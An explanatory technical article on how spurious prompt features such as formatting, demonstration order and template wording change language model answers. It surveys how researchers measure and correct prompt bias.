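# Spurious correlations in prompt design and the removal of prompt-induced bias from language models

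## Prompts, templates and how an answer is read from a model

Large language models predict text. A person gives the model a passage, called the prompt, and the model continues it. With a suitable prompt, the continuation can be a translation, a summary or the answer to an exam question, so one general model now does work for which people once trained a separate system per task. But the answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the question, such as the punctuation before the answer or the order of the solved examples. A detail that changes the output without changing the question is called a spurious prompt feature. Researchers have tried to measure and remove these effects, and most of their methods work on the numbers that determine the model's answer.

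### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on the positions to its left. The vector at the last position therefore carries information from the whole prompt. As Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the process, a final layer converts this last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

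$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

Here x is the prompt, u_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks a token (the most probable or a random draw), adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

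This procedure does not separate a question from its template, since both affect the same last vector. Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 prompt templates and measured whether the template or the question explained more of the variation in a logit. The template explained more in nine of their eleven models, all small, with at most about four billion parameters. This does not mean that templates decide most answers, because a template can also raise the logits of all the possible answers together without changing the choice between them.

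### Building the sentiment prompt

A language model can be used to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. If it is given only a very short review, such as "Amazing.", it could continue with almost anything, most likely more of the review. The prompt therefore has to make the answer a natural next word.

A prompt template is a fixed text with a slot for the input, for instance "Input: [review] Sentiment:". After "Sentiment:", a word like "Positive" is a likely continuation. In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of the field, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also include a slot for the answer in the template. This slot may be at the end of the text, as here, or in the middle as a blank to fill.

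Label words are the words in a model's answer that stand for the classes. "Positive" and "Negative" are the obvious pair, but "good" and "bad" or two letters would also work. Jurafsky and Martin give a template that lists the choices as (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, so that the next token should be one of the two letters. Many papers call the mapping from classes to label words a verbalizer. A verbalizer can also assign several words to one class and combine their logits, as in the software toolkit *OpenPrompt* (2021).

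The prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question. The two below come from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, whose own version has no instruction. With a plain statement of the task in front, the full prompt reads:

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
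Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

In a sentiment prompt that ends with the review "Amazing." and the label "Sentiment:", only "Amazing." changes when the next review comes in. The designer chose everything else, and could have written "Input:" instead of "Review:", left out the line break before "Sentiment:", or put the negative demonstration before the positive one. A human reader would hardly notice these changes. The order of the demonstrations is the oddest of these choices, because they must appear in some order but that order tells the reader nothing about the task.

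Models also seem to learn less from demonstrations than one would expect. Jurafsky and Martin note that demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results, and they attribute the main benefit to showing the task and the output format. That would make the form of the examples, which is where spurious features occur, matter a good deal.

### Reading the answer off the label words

To classify the review, a program looks at the probabilities for the token after the final "Sentiment:" and compares "Positive" with "Negative". It ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, write this as a softmax over the label words alone:

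$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_{v(l)}}}{\sum_{l'} e^{u_{v(l')}}}$$

where v(l) is the label word for class l. Dividing each label word's probability by the total for all label words comes to the same thing. Suppose "Positive" has a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other tokens. The division gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is Positive.

Multiple-choice tests work the same way, with the letters A to D as label words. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) call this the first-token readout in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They used it in October 2026 to score 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

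Dividing each answer's probability by their sum hides how small the probabilities were. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 become 0.75 and 0.25, even though the model was almost certain to write some other word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token misleads. The model may be about to open with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is", so that no answer letter comes first. Or the first token may be a letter that isn't the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which a scorer would record as A.

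*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token from the model Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model was answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring formula rescaled their probabilities and returned a plausible-looking forecast every time. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at ranking questions by whether a reader would get them right. The forecasts improved modestly when the researchers began the model's reply with words leading up to a number.

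Guo and colleagues recommend checking the "option mass", which is the total probability a model gives to the permitted answers before any rescaling. This is separate from prompt bias, which is about how the probability is split between label words such as "Positive" and "Negative". A correction that only rebalances the label words cannot help if the model would write neither.

The way an answer is read from a model affects its score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, on early open models. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, 0.637 when the model generated a letter, and 0.488 when the program compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. GPT-NeoX-20B scored highest with the full-answer method. The programs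 also worded their prompts slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Researchers often cannot choose how to read a model's answer. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its evaluation switched from token probabilities to generated letters because many companies' interfaces no longer supplied probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering add another difficulty, because the answer comes hundreds of tokens later. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit, warns that first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of that final answer. Any remedy that adjusts the probabilities of label words therefore needs access to them at the point where the model gives its answer.

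### Kinds of training

So far only the prompt has varied. Training, which comes in several kinds, changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its logits.

In pre-training, a model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of data for a particular field or task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and it is why people can simply ask a model for something. Developers usually follow it with training on human preferences between pairs of responses. Unlike these forms of training, demonstrations in a prompt do not change the model's weights.

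Prompt-based fine-tuning trains a model on examples placed in a template. Schick and Schütze used masked language models, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. They put each restaurant review into a template such as "[review] All in all, it was ___." and chose label words ranging from "terrible" for one star to "great" for five. Training then raised the probability of the right label word in the blank. With ten labelled reviews, their method reached 52.9% accuracy on the five-star task, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 21.1%, about the rate of guessing. Their method also used several templates and many unlabelled reviews, so the template does not account for the whole gain. But it does give the model a description of the task that ten examples alone could hardly convey.

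In the usual form of tuned prompt, the model stays fixed and the training data shape the prompt. An algorithm may search for the words that give the best results, guided by the model's gradients (the direction in which each change would move the score). It may instead optimise vectors that are used in place of the vectors for words. Liu and colleagues cover both methods in their survey. People can't read a prompt made of vectors, so they can't inspect it to see what it has picked up from the training data.

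### Sensitivity, bias and shortcuts

Papers on prompting use words like "bias", "instability" and "spurious" for several different faults. Three questions about the sentiment prompt keep the faults apart.

A model is prompt-sensitive if its score varies with the prompt. For example, it is sensitive to order if putting the "Beautiful film" demonstration first changes its answer for "Amazing.", or its accuracy over a thousand reviews. Zhao and colleagues raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% by reordering four demonstrations of this sort.

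Prompt bias is a prompt's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the input. It shows when someone replaces an input such as "Amazing." with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and the model still gives the two label words unequal probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' test, "Positive" got 61.8%.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a cue that fails on other data. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) gives the example of training reviews in which "not" appears only in the negative ones. The model may learn the shortcut of answering "Negative" whenever a review contains "not", and will then get "I could not stop smiling" wrong.

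Sensitivity and bias are easy to run together because a common kind of score mixes them. Ok and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and asked each one several times, rotating the options so that every option appeared once under every letter. They then looked at how unevenly the answers fell on the letters. A question on which the model sticks to the same option adds nothing to the unevenness, since its answers land once on each letter. Only questions on which the model changes its option can add to it. The standard deviation of the letters' shares is therefore exactly the product of two quantities:

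$$\text{unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate measures sensitivity as the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the rotation. The positional skew reflects bias and measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Unevenness is the product of the two, so a model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same unevenness, 0.02, as a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same unevenness from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. Someone who saw only the single score could not tell whether to steady the model's answers or to correct its preference for certain letters.

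Both tests can miss a shortcut. A model that has learned to treat "not" as negative may give the same answers under every template and every order of demonstrations, and "N/A" does not contain the word, so it would not trigger the shortcut. Finding it requires reviews in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built a test set of this kind, called HANS, for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kavumba and colleagues tested prompt-based models on HANS. The models did very well where an overlap in wording suggested the right answer, and worse than guessing where it suggested the wrong one.

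## Spurious prompt features and how much they change results

The colon after "Sentiment" is a spurious prompt feature if removing it changes the model's output but not the question being asked. Anyone can check whether the output changes by running the model with and without the colon. Checking whether the question stays the same requires a rule for when two prompts ask the same thing, and studies have used quite different rules.

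### When two formats count as equivalent

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, used a very strict rule and considered only formatting. They wrote a grammar, a small set of rules that builds prompt formats out of parts. The basic part is a field, such as "Input: [review]" in the sentiment prompt. It has a descriptor ("Input"), a separator (the colon and the space) and a slot for the text. A joining string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, links one field to the next:

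$$\text{field} = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{format} = \text{field}_1\; c\; \text{field}_2\; c \cdots c\; \text{field}_n$$

Here d is the descriptor, f sets its casing (it might turn "Input" into "INPUT"), s is the separator and c is the joining string. For lists of answer options, the grammar adds an enumerator, which labels each option with a letter, digit or Roman numeral in a form such as (A) or [A].

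Sclar and colleagues treat two formats as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors and their parts are also equivalent. By this definition, "Input: [review]" is equivalent to "INPUT - [review]" but not to "Review: [review]", which has a different descriptor, though most people would say it means the same thing. They accepted excluding such formats to be confident that the ones they compared shared a meaning. They also excluded combinations that nobody would write, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields themselves share a line. If the option labels changed from letters to numerals, they changed the instruction to match.

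### How FormatSpread searches

The spread is the best score minus the worst across a set of equivalent formats. For formats p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and a score m (here accuracy):

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

An exact measurement would run every format on every question. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, that means 320,000 runs of the model for a single task. Sclar and colleagues' algorithm, FormatSpread, gets close with far fewer. It borrows a method for a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without wasting many coins on the others. The method is called Thompson sampling, and each format plays the part of one machine:

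1. For each format i, the program keeps two counts: the questions it has tried so far (Nᵢ) and the right answers (Sᵢ). From these it forms a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows which accuracies are plausible for that format. The curve is Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ), where α and β encode a starting guess.
2. It draws one random number from each format's curve.
3. It takes the format with the highest number and runs it on a small batch of new questions, 20 at a time in the main comparison.
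4. It updates that format's counts, which narrows its curve.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has spent half the budget. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, taking the lowest number each time and keeping all the counts from the first half.

A format with few trials has a wide curve, so it sometimes draws a high number and is tested again, while a format that has failed often rarely is. With 51,200 evaluations spread over 320 formats, the method came within one accuracy point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats missed by four points, and UCB, another bandit method, missed by 11.

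Sclar and colleagues made chains of three prompt formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, which is what a random order would produce, so starting from one format and improving it step by step would not have worked.

### Spreads in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested how prompt format affects accuracy on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5. They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, since order also affects results. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

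In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the prompt with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong categories.

Adding formats to a comparison can widen the spread but not narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Across 320 formats, with one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, though they scored it by matching its output text because they could not see its probabilities. Spreads from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same number of formats and the same scoring method.

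The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A format that suited one model often did not suit the other, so testing both with the same prompt did not guarantee a fair comparison.

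### Measurements on newer models

Developers have rarely published figures on how much prompt changes affect their models' results. *POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, noted that the documents released with new models often included no analysis of it. Academic work has filled part of the gap, mostly with open models. For instance, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) covers 50 open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

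*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test that includes commercial models. It treats a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still has the information needed to find it. This rule is looser than the grammar, so it allows typos and paraphrases. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and human experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of cases, the altered prompt kept all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original prompt to the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

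| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That seems right for typos. But for extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks, which are closest to what Sclar and colleagues varied, the two commercial models lost less than two points while the smallest Llama lost more than 20. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, cutting Claude's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4 across the three most damaging word-level changes. Among the six open models, a single change altered the ranking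 in 63% of cases.

Other tests have found much smaller effects. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompt conditions on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each had equivalent scores across the conditions, to within two points. But both models scored around 98%, so there was little room for a prompt to do harm. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the separators and labels of answer options in questions about images. With one separator and 16 combinations of label and punctuation, Gemma-3's accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 78.1%.

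There appears to be no broad test of this kind on the newest generation, GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4. The nearest results come from narrow settings. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, with the benchmark's standard prompt and demonstrations, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored above 87%. On one task, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% with a simpler prompt that had no demonstrations. Removing demonstrations takes away information as well as formatting, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a spurious feature. It does suggest that a prompt's layout can still make a recent model look incapable of a task.

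### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Changing the template may change the form of a model's answer, and the scoring program may not recognise a right answer in the new form. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first was each benchmark's conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options. For the second, they gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked it whether the response was right.

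On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 among four open models (1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order). The results on mathematics problems fit the explanation well. The conventional program simplifies mathematical expressions before it compares them, and its scores were already as stable as the judge's.

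Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found a similar mechanism when varying the instructions for answer format. Across five formats, accuracy varied by 76 points for Phi-4 and by 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, averaged over seven tasks. Most of the difference came from answers that the extraction program could not read. When Phi-4 had to reply in JSON, it opened 85% of its replies with a Markdown code marker, despite an instruction not to use Markdown. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the JSON replies.

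Whether that is a scoring error depends on the purpose. The result is weak evidence of what Phi-4 knows, but the same replies would break software that expects plain JSON.

The objection also applies to the older figures. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by ranking the valid answers by probability. This avoids unreadable replies, but it returns an answer even when the model would have written something else. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they matched the text of the answer, and in 11% when they ranked probabilities. The 76-point spread is probably a poor guide to how differently LLaMA-2-13B would have answered a person.

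Hua and colleagues' evidence is about average scores, though, and their check with human annotators suggests that individual answers are less stable. The annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and that share was 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so the templates are the likely cause of these differences.

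### Stable averages and changing answers

Averages can stay still while answers change if a template that spoils some questions rescues others. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how often this happens by computing the gap between the best and worst template in two ways. The local span takes the gap for each question separately and then averages over questions. The global span first averages each template's score over all questions and then takes the gap. The global span can never be larger, and the two together give the interaction fraction:

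$$\text{interaction fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

Suppose two templates, A and B, are each tested on two questions. If A gets both questions right and B gets both wrong, A is simply better, both spans are 1, and the fraction is 0. If A gets only the first question right and B only the second, each template scores 50%, so the global span is 0, the local span is 1, and the fraction is 1. Comparing average scores would show no sensitivity in this second case, even though every answer depends on the template.

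Sadrieh applied this to four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them with several methods meant to improve robustness. On 11 tasks absent from the training data, the interaction fraction averaged 54%. It was above 70% on two tasks, which test inference and word meaning, but only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task where a few templates were bad for nearly every question. The fraction was lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen. These results suggest that few templates were best or worst across all questions, so choosing the template with the highest average would leave much of the variation.

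The 54% figure is a ratio of spans, not a share of variance, so it is sensitive to rare failures. If a model answers a question correctly with 14 of 15 templates and incorrectly with one, the local span for that question is 1, the same as for an 8–7 split.

Romanou and colleagues use a proper decomposition of variance. They record Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, for every question under every version of the prompt, and split the variance in two:

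$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{mean of } Y \text{ over prompts}\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Mean}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{variance of } Y \text{ over prompts}\big)}_{\text{prompt}}$$

A question that the model always gets right adds nothing to the second term, which measures the effect of the prompt. A question it gets right under half the prompts adds the maximum, 0.25. This prompt term made up about half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. The prompt term also combines the effects of wordings that are bad for every question and wordings that are bad for particular ones, which Sadrieh's fraction separates.

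Liu and Chu suggest why a small change can matter so much inside a model. Write h for the vector that represents the prompt at some layer, and Δh for the difference between the vectors of two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the correct answer has an approximate ceiling:

$$|\Delta \log p| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

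The first factor is how steeply the log probability changes with h. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, though one might expect the model to bring them closer together. The ceiling on how much the answer can change rose with this distance. A high ceiling allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation is weakest when the vectors are far apart. But when Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, the answers became less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

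### Hard cases for the definition

All these measurements assume that the altered prompt still asks the same question, and sometimes it may not. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asked models, using different wordings, whether a conclusion followed from statements about probability. Five positive forms gave average scores within about four points of each other. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on the negative form "does it not follow" than on the other negative forms. The benchmark counts this as a failure of robustness. In ordinary English, however, "Does it not follow that...?" is often a way of saying that it does, and a "yes" would then mean the opposite of what the scoring assumes. At least some of the drop may therefore come from the question's ambiguity.

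Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, define equivalence even more loosely. They rewrote 12,000 instructions in five ways that they call semantically equivalent, including adding unrelated background and adding hedges such as "roughly" and conditional clauses. Asking for something to be done roughly changes the request, so a different answer may be correct. Requiring a particular output format is another borderline case. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were almost level on hard mathematics problems, at 89.3% and 88.7%, but differed sharply once they had to follow format constraints, which added work to the task.

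The opposite problem arises when a prompt asks for something else but the model's results barely change. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote over 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some were good instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?". Others were misleading ("is this a sports news?") or irrelevant, with a remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences. Models that learned from a few examples, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, did as well with the irrelevant templates as with the good ones. Each model also did about as well with at least some misleading templates. Results were much worse with templates that had no text.

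The examples probably explain a good deal of this, since they show the task whatever the template. But some instruction-tuned models behaved the same way with no examples. Only T0++, which had been trained on the most datasets, scored differently with every category of template, and it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones. The other models would have looked good on a measure of prompt sensitivity. But a model should ignore the colon after "Sentiment" and still respond to the question, so low sensitivity is good only across equivalent prompts.

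In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that improve a model's results despite being unrelated to the task. A language model wrote instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task. A program then tested the remaining prompts on training questions, had the model vary the best five, and repeated this three times. It used separate validation questions to choose the final prompt. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on held-out questions from seven benchmarks. The second column shows the accuracy of the best of seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request to think step by step. The PromptWizard program tunes a relevant prompt to each benchmark.

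| Model (parameters) | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion) | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

By the definition above, these prompts are spurious features that raise accuracy. The two smallest models gained nothing over the best general-purpose prompt, and the largest gained 13 points. The comparison favours the unrelated prompts because each was the best of about a hundred candidates, while the general-purpose prompts were not tuned. Some of the baselines also look too low. With one of them, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which *Capacity, Not Format* reports at least 90% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The prompts may have partly affected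 how the model laid out its answers.

An ablation (a test that removes one ingredient) supports the same conclusion. On GPQA, gibberish with only enough English to specify the output format raised the largest model's accuracy as much as the readable prompts did. The prompts also transferred badly. OLMo 3 scored 89.7% on GSM8K with a prompt found for that benchmark, but 14.2% with one found for a set of medical questions.

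Batorski and colleagues then searched for prompts that would elicit a particular answer rather than improve accuracy. Prompts about being first led the 27-billion-parameter model to pick option A on 99.9% of questions in a science benchmark, compared with 89.9% when they told it directly to choose the first answer. In the same kind of test on GPQA, gibberish prompts produced the target answer only 57% of the time.

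## Prompt bias, or the answer a template favours before any question is asked

Batorski and colleagues had to search for prompts that would make a model choose option A. Ordinary prompts also favour some answers over others, though nobody designed them to. The "N/A" test reveals this prompt bias by giving the model nothing to judge.

### Running the template empty

GPT-3's 61.8% probability for "Positive" came from a single prompt with "N/A" in place of the review. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure depends on the demonstrations, their order and the format, so the bias has to be measured again for each new prompt.

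Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, call this method prompt-only querying and apply it to templates that test factual knowledge. One template is "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion", where [X] is the subject and the model fills in [MASK]. When they replaced [X] with a meaningless token, BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answered "Christian" when the subject was Albanians. When they subtracted the model's internal vector for the empty template from its vector for the full question, the answer changed to "Muslim", which the benchmark counts as correct.

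The method assumes that the placeholder has no content of its own. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that this does not hold for "N/A". When they used it to estimate and cancel GPT-J's bias on sentiment tasks, the correction overshot and the answers leaned towards the positive class, which suggests that "N/A" itself reads as slightly negative. A single random English word worked better on average, and a string of random words as long as a typical input worked better still.

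It also assumes, by convention, that equal probabilities are the right answer to an empty question. Someone who had to guess the religion of an unnamed group might sensibly name a common one. Such a guess does harm when it outweighs the evidence in the question, as it did for the Albanians.

### Putting a number on the tilt

Xu and colleagues compare the probabilities from the empty template with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

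$$\mathrm{JS}(P, U) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{A(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y U(y)\log\frac{U(y)}{A(y)}, \qquad A = \frac{P+U}{2}$$

P(y) is the probability of answer y under the empty template, U is the uniform distribution and A is their average. The divergence is zero if P is uniform and grows as P becomes more lopsided. Comparing P and U with their average, rather than with each other, keeps the result finite even if some answer has a probability of zero. Across 41 kinds of fact, handwritten and paraphrased templates had similar divergences on average, while templates that an algorithm had tuned on training data reached 0.6.

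Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use the total variation distance, and they apply it to a model's answers to real questions. They balance the test set so that each option is correct equally often, and then compare the shares:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(G, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |G(x) - M(x)|$$

G(x) is the share of questions whose correct answer is x, and M(x) is the share on which the model answers x. In a 2023 experiment, LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with each of the four letters correct for 250 of them. It chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. These shares differ from 25% by 9.6, 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 points, which add up to 23.8. The distance between G and M is half of that, 11.9 points or 0.119, so about 12% of the answers would have to move to other letters to make the shares equal.

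The largest possible distance is 0.5 for two options and 0.75 for four, so the same value means a stronger bias on yes-or-no questions than on questions with four options. The largest possible Jensen–Shannon value also rises with the number of options.

The two measures can disagree because they measure different things. GPT-3's 61.8% on "N/A" has a total variation distance of 0.118 from an even split, but that distance isn't the share of real reviews the bias would cause it to misclassify. A strongly worded review would outweigh that bias, while a lukewarm one might not. A model that misunderstands one class of questions may also give lopsided answers without favouring any answer on an empty template.

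The distance on real answers does show how much a tilt can lower accuracy. On bAbI, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a distance of 0.410, which means it gave the same answer about 91% of the time. A model that does this can't score above 59% on a balanced test, even if all its other answers are right, and Llama scored 59.0%. It must have been telling the yes questions from the no questions much better than its score suggests, and when Bhatt and Ivanova corrected the tilt, its accuracy rose to about 88%.

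### What pulls the answer one way

Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's bias toward certain answers to three causes. They varied the four demonstrations in a sentiment prompt for the 2.7-billion-parameter version and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a balanced set of reviews.

If one label was more common among the demonstrations, the model gave that label far too often, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. The bias also affected open-ended questions. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four solved examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. This may explain why a single demonstration can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the one label it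 had seen.

Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, the model was strongly biased towards "Negative". When three positive examples were followed by one negative, it answered "Negative" on nearly 90% of reviews, so the last label outweighed the majority. In the factual task, the model overpredicted the answers of the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, and those of the last two by 14 and 16 points. This bias helps to explain why accuracy changed so much when Zhao and colleagues reordered the same four examples.

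Common token bias comes from pre-training, which makes words that were frequent in the training text more probable as answers. On DBPedia, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the two topics were equally common in the test. Across the 14 label words, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67. This suggests that frequency affects the model's choices, but 14 words is a small sample, and the words differ in more than frequency.

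Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" a probability above 50% on many negative reviews. It still ranked the reviews well, and moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have raised its accuracy to 94%.

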